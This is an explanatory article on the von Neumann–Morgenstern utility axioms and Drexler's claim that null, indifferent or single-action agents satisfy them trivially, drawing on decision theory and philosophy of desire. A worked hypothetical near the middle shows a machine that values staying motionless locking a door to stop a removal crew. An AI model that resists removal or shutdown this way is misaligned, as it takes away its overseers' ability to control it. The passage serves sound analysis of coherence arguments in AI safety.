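# Null, indifferent and single-action agents: how easily the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are satisfied and what they do not imply

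## The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) utility theorem is a result in decision theory, the study of how agents choose and how they ought to choose. According to the theorem, if an agent's preferences between gambles obey four conditions, the VNM axioms, then each outcome can be assigned a number, its utility, so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern set out the axioms in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944) and published a proof in the second edition (1947). The theorem was later used in arguments about how advanced artificial intelligence would behave, and in 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler objected that an agent can satisfy the axioms while doing nothing.

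The theorem answered an older doubt about whether utility numbers mean anything. Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other "ordinalists" held that choices are the only secure evidence about people's utilities, and that they reveal only how people rank their options. Wolfgang Schwarz, in his online textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of someone who chooses tea over coffee and coffee over milk. Utilities of 3, 2 and 1 fit those choices, and so do 100, 0 and −8.

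Knowing the order of someone's preferences over outcomes is enough to choose between sure things, but not enough to choose between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with an example. A fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, so it beats a fifty-fifty gamble between outcomes numbered 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. If the 5 is relabelled as 10, the order of the four outcomes stays the same, but the second gamble now averages 5 and beats the first. The philosopher Frank Ramsey solved this problem in 1926 by also considering people's preferences between gambles, which determine more than an order, and von Neumann rediscovered the solution.

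### Lotteries and the four axioms

An outcome is whatever the utility function assigns a number to. Philosophers often want a richer definition. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, takes a final outcome to be a description of the world that captures everything the agent cares about, but the mathematics doesn't require this. A lottery is a list of outcomes with probabilities that sum to one, so a sure outcome is a lottery with a single entry. The prize in a lottery can itself be a lottery, and the theory treats such a compound lottery as identical to the simple lottery with the same final probabilities. The expression pL + (1−p)M stands for the lottery that yields L with probability p and M otherwise.

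Preferences compare lotteries. L ≽ M means that the agent ranks L at least as high as M. If L ≽ M but not M ≽ L, the agent strictly prefers L, written L ≻ M. If both hold, the agent is indifferent, written L ~ M. The axioms apply to every possible lottery over the outcomes, including those that nobody will ever offer.

- Completeness: for any L and M, either L ≽ M or M ≽ L, or both. The agent may rank two lotteries as equal but may not leave them unranked.
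- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is a probability p for which pL + (1−p)N ~ M. Some mixture of the top and bottom lotteries is exactly as good as the middle one, so no outcome is so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a real improvement.
- Independence: for any L, M and N and any p strictly between 0 and 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1−p)N ≽ pM + (1−p)N. Mixing the same third lottery into both sides, in the same proportion, leaves the ranking alone.

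*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) motivates the independence axiom with a coin that someone has tossed and covered. If it landed heads, the agent gets N whatever it chose. If it landed tails, the agent gets whichever of L and M it chose, so only the comparison of L with M can matter.

The theorem requires both directions of the "if and only if" in independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and Schwarz both state only one, from the plain comparison to the mixed one, which is too weak. For example, an agent that ranks one sure prize above everything else and ties all the rest satisfies the one-way condition. No utility function fits this agent, because a half chance of the special prize would have to be worth more than no chance, and the agent ranks them equally. The condition must also exclude p = 0, where both mixtures are simply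 N. Otherwise, only an agent indifferent between all lotteries could satisfy it.

Critics have disputed each of these axioms. On completeness, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to rank two more people becoming literate against two more people reaching the age of sixty. On continuity, many people say they would not accept any chance of death for $10, though they would presumably cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a $10 bill.

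The best-known violation of the axioms, described by the French economist Maurice Allais, concerns independence. In a draw from a hundred tickets, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with 33 tickets for $2,500, 66 for $2,400 and one for nothing. Many of the same people prefer 33 tickets for $2,500 to 34 tickets for $2,400 when all the other tickets pay nothing. The second pair is the first with the $2,400 prize on 66 tickets replaced by nothing in both options, so independence requires anyone who prefers the sure $2,400 to prefer the 34 tickets as well. The first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) to exceed 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires the reverse, so no utilities for the three sums of money can fit both. As a condition on preferences, then, the axioms rule out some that many people have.

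### The theorem in both directions

For a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that, for a finite set of outcomes, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u from outcomes to real numbers such that L ≽ M exactly when EU(L) ≥ EU(M). They also proved that any other function u′ that represents the same preferences has the form u′ = au + b, with a > 0. This is a positive affine transformation, which changes only the unit and zero point of the utility scale. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) gives a computer-checked version of the proof, written in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL.

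An agent that ranks lotteries by expected utility satisfies all the axioms. Completeness and transitivity hold because real numbers are ordered. Independence holds because multiplying two numbers by the same positive p and adding the same amount to each doesn't change which is larger. For continuity, if M ranks between L and N, the mixture pL + (1 − p)N has the same expected utility as M when p = (EU(M) − EU(N)) / (EU(L) − EU(N)). If L and N have equal expected utility, any p works.

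The utility function u is built from the agent's preferences, and a case with three outcomes shows most of the idea. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We can set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1 because the choice of scale is free. By continuity, there is some probability p for which the traveller is indifferent between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives Cardiff with probability p and Amsterdam otherwise. If p is 3/4, then u(Bangkok) = 3/4·1 + 1/4·0 = 3/4.

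That one indifference point settles comparisons that the bare order leaves open. Consider two lotteries:

| Lottery | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 + 0.5·0.75 = 0.575 |

The traveller must prefer the first, and it is possible to see why without mentioning utility. Independence permits swapping Bangkok, inside the second lottery, for the gamble that the traveller ranks level with it. A half chance of a 3/4 chance of Cardiff is a chance of 0.375, which with the original 0.2 makes 0.575. So the second lottery is as good as a 57.5% chance of Cardiff and Amsterdam otherwise, and the first offers 60%. For any finite set of outcomes the proof follows the same recipe: give the best outcome 1 and the worst 0, give each outcome in between the chance of the best at which the agent is indifferent,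 then reduce every lottery to a chance of the best against the worst. (If the agent ranks best and worst level, any constant will serve as u.)

Changing the scale does not change the ranking of the lotteries. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok must be 4, and the two lotteries have expected utilities of 3.4 and 3.3. Schwarz compares utility with temperature as people measured it before the nineteenth century. Ten and twenty degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so "twice as hot" is meaningless, but comparisons between differences are the same on both scales. Likewise, it is meaningless to call an outcome's utility high in absolute terms. The same utility function can represent a traveller who finds all three cities wonderful and one who finds them all dreary.

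The theorem provides a compact description of an agent's preferences. Three outcomes generate infinitely many lotteries, but three numbers, two of them arbitrary, record every preference between those lotteries. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call a utility function an encoding of a preference relation, which seems apt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* explains that a theorist can start with utilities and derive what the agent should prefer, or start with preferences and derive the utilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did the second. On that reading, u summarizes preferences the agent already has, and the agent does not choose by consulting u.

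The axioms do not specify what counts as an outcome or which outcomes an agent should prefer. An outcome can be a holiday, a sum of money, a state of the world on some date, or a complete history of what the agent saw and did. A traveller who ranks Amsterdam first and Cardiff last can satisfy the axioms, and so can one with the opposite ranking.

### Having the preferences, and choosing as if one had them

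"The agent satisfies the axioms" can mean two things. In the stronger sense, the agent has VNM preferences, meaning that it ranks all the lotteries and its ranking obeys the four axioms. In the weaker sense, the agent's observed choices are compatible with the axioms, meaning that a single ranking that obeys the axioms would make all those choices optimal, even if the agent doesn't have that ranking or any other.

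A person's observed choices can be compatible with the axioms even when her preferences violate them. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, which violates transitivity. An observer who has only seen her choose A over B and B over C can explain both choices by assigning A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0. Her choices remain compatible with the axioms until she is offered a choice between A and C and takes C.

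The theorem needs a ranking of every lottery, but Schwarz points out that von Neumann's method relies on many choices that most real agents never face. Schwarz therefore separates preference as a disposition to choose from preference as a ranking by the agent's present beliefs and desires, and argues that the theorem at best yields utilities from the ranking. Many economists instead treat preference as nothing more than choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that completeness then holds automatically, provided the agent always has to choose something. This is because the economists' view doesn't require the choice to reflect a judgement.

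Choices also don't reveal whether the chosen option was tied with another. An option is optimal if the agent ranks it at least as high as every other available option, and uniquely optimal if the agent ranks it strictly above them all. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, draws nearly the same distinction by separating the choices that an agent's preferences permit, those they make mandatory, and those the agent actually makes. In Bradley's example, if someone takes a banana when an apple is also available, we can infer that her preferences permitted the banana but not that they ruled out the apple, because she may have been indifferent or unable to compare the two. Preferences can therefore explain why an agent avoided some options, but typically not why it chose one permitted option over another. Bradley explains that choice by other factors,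 such as the framing of the problem or local conventions.

Economists who test real purchases against the theory of choice require more than that the consumer maximises some utility function. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah, 2024) surveys the work that grew out of Afriat's theorem of 1967, which identifies the data that a consumer could have produced by maximising a continuous and *increasing* utility function. Without the requirement that utility be increasing, a constant function would fit any set of purchases, because it makes every basket optimal.

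### The money pump

The usual argument for obeying the axioms is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves someone who violates them poorer with nothing gained in return. In Schwarz's version, the person who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A starts with C. Because she prefers each new item to the one she holds, she pays a penny to swap C for B, another to swap B for A, and a third to swap A for C. She now has what she started with but is three pence poorer, and the trader can repeat the cycle until she has no money left.

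As it stands, the argument has a gap, which Schwarz also describes. If she knows what offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last one. At the third offer she would give up A for C. Accepting the second offer therefore means ending with C, three pence poorer, and she would rather stop at B, one penny poorer. The money pump fails because she makes only one trade, for something she prefers to what she had.

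Gustafsson repairs it by asking for the money first. She now starts with A and gets up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the sequence. The first is to pay a penny and keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. She reasons backwards. At the last offer she would take C, so at the second she is choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first she is therefore choosing between B and A minus a penny, and she pays provided that she prefers A to B by more than a penny's worth. Her preferences lead her to pay even though she knew every step in advance and could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

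Arguments of this type, called coherence arguments, aim to show that an agent that violates the axioms will do worse, by its own standards, than it could have done. Gustafsson thinks that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but only "almost" a money pump for continuity. The argument for completeness needs noticeably more assumptions than the one against cyclic preferences, including a principle of caution about what one might later choose between unranked options. All of these arguments need only a possible series of offers, not an actual one, because they concern the structure of the agent's preferences rather than any particular purchase.

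The woman with the circular preferences can also escape by insisting that "A minus a penny, when I could have kept A" is a different outcome from plain "A minus a penny", and that she ranks it below B. Gustafsson points out that if agents may divide outcomes as finely as they like, any sequence of choices is compatible with the requirements of rationality. To rule this out, he adds the principle that two outcomes count as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. This principle is reasonable, but it is not one of the four axioms.

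## Drexler's claim, and the agent that does nothing

Eric Drexler's objection relies on the weaker sense of satisfying the axioms, which requires only that an agent's choices fit some ranking that obeys them. Drexler makes the objection in one short paragraph, section 6.4 of *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford. He writes that to violate the axioms manifestly, an agent must make choices "incompatible with any possible utility function".

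He then names three agents that can't make such choices. A null agent takes no actions, so it makes no choices that could conflict. An indifferent agent values all outcomes equally, so it never picks one it ranks below another. An agent that acts only once never makes a second choice that could conflict with the first. Drexler concludes that VNM rationality "can be a trivial constraint".

Taken literally, the opening premise sets a condition that every agent meets, since a constant utility function makes any choice optimal. Drexler presumably has in mind choices that reveal definite preferences, such as paying to swap one thing for another. The word "manifestly" also matters, because an agent that acts only once may have circular preferences and never get the chance to show them, whereas an indifferent agent does have a ranking that obeys all four axioms.

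"Can be trivial" means that some agents satisfy the axioms without doing anything interesting, and three examples are enough to prove that. They don't prove that the axioms are easy to satisfy for an agent with definite preferences and many gambles to choose between. The people in Allais's example violate the axioms with just two choices, provided that they care only about the sums of money. In the rest of his paragraph, Drexler also lists things that even an active VNM-rational system need not do, such as seeking reward or pursuing distant outcomes, but those claims need their own arguments.

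Just before this paragraph, Drexler writes that an agent meeting the VNM conditions must choose actions that maximise the expected value of some function. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about how the agent ranks lotteries. Drexler's claim about actions also assumes that the agent can act and that it does what it ranks highest. These assumptions are reasonable for a shopper or a gambler, but a null agent may not satisfy them.

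### What Drexler wanted the claim for

In the report, Drexler opposes a common picture of advanced AI as a single mind pursuing a goal. He proposes instead a large set of AI services, each performing a task such as translating a text, designing a machine or developing further AI systems. Together they could do whatever a superintelligent agent could. One reply is that a collection of highly capable, rational systems would amount to one powerful agent anyway. Drexler calls the case for that idea "extraordinarily weak" and argues against it in section 6.

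Drexler grants that if a service counts as an agent, VNM rationality is a reasonable condition for calling it optimal. This concedes little, because the three trivial agents also satisfy the axioms. He then considers predictive models that act as fixed functions. A translation model turns one string of text into another, and other models predict the next state or whether people would approve of an outcome. Superhuman knowledge could improve such a model's performance, but Drexler argues that applying a function cannot violate the axioms. He imagines a car that drives wherever its passenger asks and steers with the help of an extremely capable predictor of human disapproval.

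However, being fixed does not protect a function from the money pump. A fixed function can return A when given A and B, B when given B and C, and C when given A and C. If someone connects its outputs to a trading account, the account will pay for swaps in a circle, like the woman in the money pump. The translation model is protected because its outputs are not choices between options that it ranks, and that depends on what people connect it to.

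Drexler's next step concerns the whole collection. Even if every service satisfies the axioms, the collection need not, because there is no canonical way to combine the utilities of several agents. An old example from voting theory makes this concrete. Suppose three services rank three plans, and the system acts on majority vote:

| Service | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | A | B | C |
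| Safety checker | B | C | A |
| Cost estimator | C | A | B |

Two of the three services rank A above B, two rank B above C, and two rank C above A. Each service's ranking is transitive, but the majority's preferences form a cycle, so no utility function represents them.

Drexler appeals to game theory, in which interacting rational agents can reach one outcome when they would all prefer another. He adds that a user may want services to oppose each other, with one proposing plans and another attacking them. A user can also choose between competing services, and treating the two as a single entity assumes away that choice. He therefore calls the two models "fundamentally, structurally inequivalent".

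That last point shows that the models differ, but competing services might still collude. Drexler answers that fixed functions cannot negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. This is true, but it leaves out systems that keep learning. He also concedes that people could assemble services into a unitary agent, and that troublesome agent-like behaviour might emerge unintentionally, as powerful agents once evolved from lesser cognitive systems. So the argument removes one reason for expecting a single maximiser, that the VNM theorem requires it, but other reasons might still be good.

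### Prisoners, idlers and rocks

Drexler defines the null agent only as one that takes no actions. That definition covers cases as different as a prisoner in chains, who may have strong preferences but no options; an idler, who has options but stays where she is; and a rock, which has neither options nor preferences.

The idler is harder to assess because staying put may itself be a choice. If she keeps A when offered B one day, and keeps B when offered A another day, both responses are optimal under a ranking that ties A with B. If she also ignores a free ten-pound note, her behaviour still fits a constant utility function, or one that values sitting still, so she satisfies the four axioms. But it no longer fits any function on which more money is always better, so she fails the economists' stricter test.

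The agent may also do nothing because she cannot compare A with B. In that case she violates completeness, but her behavior looks the same to an observer as before.

A rock has no preferences, so L ≽ M never holds, whatever L and M are. It is worth checking this empty ranking against the axioms one at a time:

- Transitivity begins "if L ≽ M and M ≽ N". That never happens, so the rock cannot break it.
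- Continuity begins "if L ≽ M ≽ N", and the rock cannot break that either.
- Independence requires L ≽ M to hold exactly when the corresponding comparison between mixtures holds. Neither ever does, so the two always agree.
- Completeness requires L ≽ M or M ≽ L, and the rock fails this for every pair. It even fails when L and M are the same lottery, because completeness then requires L ≽ L.

The rock therefore satisfies three of the four axioms but violates completeness for every pair of lotteries. No utility function can represent its empty ranking, because every number is at least as large as itself, so any utility function would give L ≽ L. An indifferent agent also has no preference for one thing over another, but it ranks every lottery at least as high as every other. It therefore satisfies all four axioms, and a constant utility function represents it.

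A null agent with no preferences therefore satisfies the axioms only in the sense that its behaviour is compatible with them. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour, even a rock's, is consistent with coherence, because the agent could have a utility function that rates that history above every other.

One could try to supply the missing ranking by asking how the thing would choose between two histories if it had plenty of time to think. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected in 2018 that one can also ask this about a thermostat or a rock. If rocks and thermostats can't choose, we need an account of choosing that excludes them and includes an AI system.

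The thermostat is harder to exclude than the rock. Its behavior varies with circumstances, and supposing that it "prefers" twenty degrees predicts that behavior well. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes a popular definition of desire from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, for whom desiring something is being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. Believing something, for Stalnaker, is being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. The rock has no desires under these definitions because it has no dispositions to act. The thermostat does have such a disposition, so a generous reader could credit it with a belief about the temperature and a desire to change it.

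### The robot that just twitches

Shah's best-known example is a robot that does nothing but twitch. Any behaviour fits some utility function, so one could describe the robot as a perfect maximiser of expected utility. A reader objected that such a robot might be dangerous, because a robot that aimed to twitch in the future might try to gain control of resources to avoid breaking down.

Shah agreed that a robot with that aim would be a threat, but denied that his robot had it. The robot he had in mind was a random number generator connected to motor controls, with nothing in it that calculates utilities. If it breaks down, it stops twitching, and the utility function that fits its behaviour is one that assigns high utility to a breakdown at that moment. The reader had also asked how the robot's utility added up over time. Shah replied that he hadn't used a utility function to define the robot.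 An observer can always write one down afterwards, but it doesn't produce the robot's movements.

In *Comment on Coherence Arguments Do Not Imply Goal Directed Behavior*, a reply to Shah, Ronny Fernandez accepts the distinction between a robot that just twitches and one that maximises twitching, and accepts that being describable as a maximiser doesn't make something goal-directed. But Fernandez argues that when it is a good idea to model an agent as a maximiser, its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the person doing the modelling. This seems right in many cases, and it explains why the twitching robot feels like a trick. An observer needs a record of the random twitches to write a utility function that fits them, and the function doesn't help predict the next one. Saying that a robot "wants to reach the charger" does help predict what it will do when someone blocks its usual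 route. But a model's usefulness depends on the agent and on what the observer knows, and the axioms don't mention either.

Philosophers ran into the same problem with people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) considers the simple theory that to desire something is to be disposed to act so as to bring it about. On this theory, a woman who tends to stutter desires to stutter, which is absurd. The usual fix requires a disposition to do whatever she *believes* is likely to bring it about. She doesn't look for ways to stutter more, so she doesn't count as desiring to stutter. Shah's robot is like her, but the robot in the reader's objection meets the stricter requirement.

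Someone can meet even the stricter requirement without having the desire. The philosopher Dennis Stampe described a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way because of that belief. He is disposed to do what he believes will bring about a double fault, but he doesn't want one.

The same distinction, between doing nothing and wanting nothing to happen, applies to a null agent. One machine has its motors disconnected, while another values each minute in which it stays motionless. If nothing disturbs them, the two look the same for as long as anyone watches. Suppose ten minutes remain and a removal crew will arrive after the first. If the second machine does nothing, there is an 80% chance that the crew will carry it around for the other nine minutes. It could instead spend the first minute locking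 the door, which would certainly keep them out.

Staying still has an expected value of 1 + 0.2·9 = 2.8 motionless minutes, and locking the door has a value of 9, so the machine that values stillness gets up and locks the door. The disconnected machine does nothing, and the crew carries it away.

Not every utility function that favours inaction leads to a locked door. Suppose a machine assigns 1 to histories in which it never acts and 0 to all others, and that being carried does not count as acting. Locking the door would guarantee it a utility of 0, so it never does, and the crew may do as they please. The door-locker acts because it values each motionless minute and acting now can gain it more of them later, but no amount of later inaction can make up for an action if the machine values only never acting. All three machines behave identically in the quiet room, so nobody could learn which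 of them will resist by watching them there. Sending in the crew would identify the door-locker, but the disconnected machine and the one that values never acting would still look the same.

### The Weather Watchers

Shah's robot moves without wanting anything. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson describes the reverse case, the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures "rooted to the ground, profoundly interested in the local weather". They have sensations, emotions, beliefs and desires, but they lack the physiology for any kind of behaviour and are not even disposed to behave.

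Strawson used the Weather Watchers to argue against the theory that desire is a disposition to act, but they are also examples of null agents. One Weather Watcher may prefer sun to cloud and cloud to rain, and rank all gambles over the three by expected utility, so her preferences satisfy the VNM axioms. Her neighbour may prefer sun to cloud, cloud to rain, and rain to sun, which violates transitivity. The rock between them has no preferences, which violates completeness. An observer would record the same behaviour for all three. Moving them would not reveal the difference either, because a Weather Watcher who hated being moved could do nothing about it.

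Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, sides with Strawson against the objection that the Weather Watchers have dispositions because they would act if they had working bodies. A paralysed person, Milligan says, is still an agent and still has dispositions, which is part of what makes paralysis frustrating. The Weather Watchers would first have to be turned into agents, and Strawson does not allow that as one of the conditions that trigger a disposition. Without some such rule, Milligan points out, a pile of chemicals matching those in his body would be disposed to applaud at the end of *Tristan und Isolde*, provided someone first arranged them into him.

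Strawson's rule also answers the part of Shah's objection about rocks, because a rock that could think would no longer be a rock. The part about thermostats still stands, since a thermostat already responds to temperature without being changed.

Milligan wants a stricter rule, which also forbids changes in what someone believes is desirable and in what she believes would bring it about. He argues that if new beliefs could count as a trigger, we could say Gandhi had Jack the Ripper's disposition to murder, only with an extra condition. The part of the rule about values is persuasive, but the part about means is less so, because a woman who would act as soon as she learned how to get what she wants seems disposed to act already. Milligan answers that she is only disposed to acquire a disposition. According to him, *Galen Strawson and the Weather Watchers* (Smith 1998) treats this distinction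 as a quibble.

The philosophers Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Weather Watchers have desires at all. *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018), a blog post, describes their reply. They hold that a person doesn't desire something if she believes every kind of act is useless for bringing it about. They also hold that nobody desires what she thinks is already the case, since she would have nothing left to do.

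Oddly, on Döring and Eker's view, an agent that sits still because everything is as it likes loses its desire once it believes the desire is satisfied, and regains it as soon as something goes wrong. The blog post compares desire to a magnetic field, which is still there after someone smashes the compass. The comparison is a good one, and in any case the VNM axioms require the ranking to persist, because they apply to preferences between the present state and its alternatives whether or not there is anything to do about them.

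Strawson thinks that experience, not a disposition to act, distinguishes a Weather Watcher from a rock. He defines a mental being as one that there is something it is like to be, and he holds that only such a being can have mental states. He imagines a device with a round hole and a square hole that sorts circles and squares into separate boxes. Even if we say the device can tell circles from squares, he doesn't count this as a mental ability, because the device experiences nothing. Strawson admits that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument".

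In *Wanting and Affect*, Roughley agrees that the Weather Watchers example shows that wanting is not fundamentally a disposition to act, but he finds little argument for Strawson's further claim that wanting is linked to pleasure and displeasure. *Artificial Persons* (2026), which is about whether a being without feelings could count as a person in political philosophy, still lists Strawson on one side of the disagreement and Smith and Stalnaker on the other. On Strawson's account, a machine without experience has no desires, however well its behaviour fits a utility function. Stalnaker's account allows that it may have desires, with its behaviour across different circumstances as the evidence.

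The Weather Watchers are also a problem for the money-pump argument. Gustafsson's arguments require only a possible series of offers, not an actual trader. But the neighbour who prefers sun to cloud, cloud to rain and rain to sun would have to become an agent before she could accept even a possible offer, and under Strawson's rule, what she would do then doesn't count. A defender of the axioms can still say that the structure of her preferences is faulty, but it is harder to say that the fault makes her worse off by her own standards, because she gets the same weather whatever she prefers.

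## The agent that values all outcomes equally

Unlike the Weather Watchers, who have preferences but cannot act on them, Drexler's indifferent agent can do whatever other agents do. But it values all outcomes equally, so nothing it does can turn out better or worse by its own standards.

For this agent L ≽ M is true whatever L and M are, which makes the axioms easy to check:

- Completeness requires at least one of L ≽ M and M ≽ L. Both hold.
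- Transitivity requires L ≽ N whenever L ≽ M and M ≽ N. L ≽ N always holds.
- Continuity requires some probability p that makes pL + (1−p)N exactly as good as M. Every p does.
- Independence requires L ≽ M and the comparison between the mixtures to be both true or both false. They are always both true.

The rock satisfied transitivity and continuity because their conditions were never met. For the indifferent agent, the conditions are always met and the conclusions always hold. But many textbooks state continuity and independence in terms of strict preference. HET Website's *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, for instance, states continuity for options where f ≻ g ≻ h, and requires one mixture of f and h to be better than g and another to be worse. The indifferent agent satisfies this version only because it never strictly prefers anything. The same is true of independence when it is worded as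 "if L ≻ M, then the mixture with L is better".

The axioms exclude an agent that is indifferent between all sure outcomes but enjoys gambling. If every sure outcome has a utility of 7, every lottery over them also has an expected utility of 7. The philosopher Edward Elliott (2019), in *Betting against the Zen Monk*, points out that most rival theories have the same implication, including those that allow for attitudes to risk. No choice involves any risk if every result is equally good.

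Every option is optimal for the indifferent agent. Suppose someone offers it tea, coffee or milk every morning for ten days. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible records of what it takes, and all of them maximise its expected utility. An agent that always ranked tea first, coffee second and milk third could produce only one of them, taking tea every day. The indifferent agent may also pay a penny for each of a series of swaps that ends with the drink it started with, but this money pump doesn't leave it worse off by its own preferences, because it values being poorer and being richer equally.

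Researchers who infer preferences from behaviour often use a noisier model of choice, which does predict how this agent will behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most common such model, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of choosing an option c is proportional to exp(β·EU(c)). The number β measures how reliably the agent takes the better option. If tea, coffee and milk all have an expected utility of 7, the agent takes each a third of the time, whatever β is. An agent with strong preferences and a β of zero would behave identically. The prediction comes entirely from the assumption about noise, because the VNM axioms don't require an agent to break ties evenly.

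### Picking without preferring

Philosophers have long puzzled over how anyone can act when no option is better than another. In the usual version, Buridan's ass stands hungry between two equal piles of hay and starves. Pettigrew's review of *Normal Rationality* also mentions al-Ghazali's hungry man, who must take one of two identical dates. "Picking and Choosing" (1977), by Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser, is an influential paper on the puzzle. By its definition, quoted in Cass Sunstein's *Picking vs. Choosing*, someone chooses when what she takes is "determined by the differences in one's preferences". She picks when she is indifferent between the options.

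Pettigrew explains that picking is so common because a shopper usually doesn't know or care about the differences between cans of soup, even though no two are exactly alike. The shopper may follow a rule, such as always taking the left-hand can, which spares her from dithering and perhaps takes less effort than choosing at random. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser add in a footnote that such rules refute the theory that choices reveal preferences, since she adopted her rule because she was indifferent.

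Later work defends picking as rational. *What can we Learn from Buridan's Ass?* argues that taking one of several equally good options is both possible and perfectly reasonable. According to *The Concept of Picking*, when reasons don't single out one option, the agent relies on a causal process unrelated to reasons.

But the shopper is indifferent only about *which* can she gets. She wants soup and would rather not stand in the aisle all day, so she has a reason to adopt a rule. The totally indifferent agent has no such reason, because standing in the aisle until the shop closes is as good for it as going home with soup. It is also indifferent about whether to adopt a rule and which one. Some causal process must therefore determine whether it takes a can and which one it takes, because its preferences explain neither.

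In her mid-1980s essay *Opting*, Ullmann-Margalit argued that standard decision theory applies mainly to medium-sized decisions, and that very small and very big ones need separate treatment. For the indifferent agent, every decision is very small, even those that anyone else would consider very big.

The process that breaks the ties can be as complex as the builder likes. A robot that values all outcomes equally could play whatever move a strong chess program recommends. It would beat nearly everyone without caring whether it wins, and someone who assumed that it wanted to win would predict its moves far better than someone who knew only its utility function. If the builder replaced the chess program with one that breaks into computers, the robot would become dangerous while remaining indifferent. An economist who equates preference with choice would object that a robot which reliably plays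 to win does prefer winning. That objection keeps preference tied to behaviour, but only by denying that the robot is indifferent.

### The monk who will not bet

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), the philosophers Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen Buddhist monk who looks across a valley and believes that the mountain on the other side is Everest, not K2. Nobody can get him to bet on these beliefs, because he is "indifferent among all things". They argued that if such a monk is even conceivable, any theory that ties degrees of belief to preferences by definition is false.

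Those theories start from an attractive idea about betting. Let B be a bet that pays $1 if some claim is true and nothing otherwise. Someone who likes money will value B more highly the more confident she is of the claim. As Elliott sets out the idea, her degree of belief is

P(claim) = (U(B) − U($0)) / (U($1) − U($0)).

If she values the bet two-thirds of the way from nothing to a dollar, her degree of belief in the claim is 2/3. The monk assigns the same utility to the bet, the dollar and nothing, so for him the formula gives 0/0.

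Elliott sharpens the problem with two monks, Zee and Zed, who are both totally indifferent but believe different things. Suppose Zee is 90% sure the mountain is Everest and Zed is only 10% sure. They have the same preferences, so even someone who knew all their preferences couldn't use them to tell which monk is which.

A common response is that a monk who values all outcomes equally isn't possible, since even he would surely prefer an end to suffering over a kick in the shins. Elliott likes to think that the monk is possible, and argues that it hardly matters, because some sets of preferences that include real likes and dislikes also fit more than one set of beliefs. He concludes that a person's present preferences don't always determine all her beliefs. People often read Frank Ramsey and the statistician Leonard Savage as saying that they do, but Elliott doubts that either believed this.

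An interpreter can also use evidence other than preferences. The philosopher David Lewis proposed a principle of charity, under which we should credit people with the beliefs their experience supports. A monk who has spent years looking at Everest presumably believes it is there, whatever bets he would accept.

Eriksson and Hájek's description of the monk is ambiguous, though, because they say both that he has no preferences and that he is indifferent among all things. If he values all things equally, he satisfies all four VNM axioms, but if he has no view about how they compare, he violates completeness, as the rock does.

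### Telling a tie from a gap

The usual way to tell indifference from incomparability is the small-improvement test. The philosopher Elliott Thornley illustrates it with someone who can have either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album, and who prefers neither to the other. Suppose we add a dollar to the egg. If she was indifferent, she should now prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, because u(egg) = u(album) and u(egg + $1) > u(egg) together imply u(egg + $1) > u(album). If she prefers the egg with the dollar to the egg alone, but still doesn't prefer it to the album, then she wasn't indifferent, and no utility function fits her preferences. Thornley says she has a "preferential gap" between the egg and the album.

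The table shows what three agents might take from each pair. The first two like dollars.

| Offer | Egg and album tied | Egg and album unranked | Everything tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg or album | Either | Either | Either |
| Egg + $1 or egg | Egg + $1 | Egg + $1 | Either |
| Egg + $1 or album | Egg + $1 | Either | Either |
| Egg or album + $1 | Album + $1 | Either | Either |

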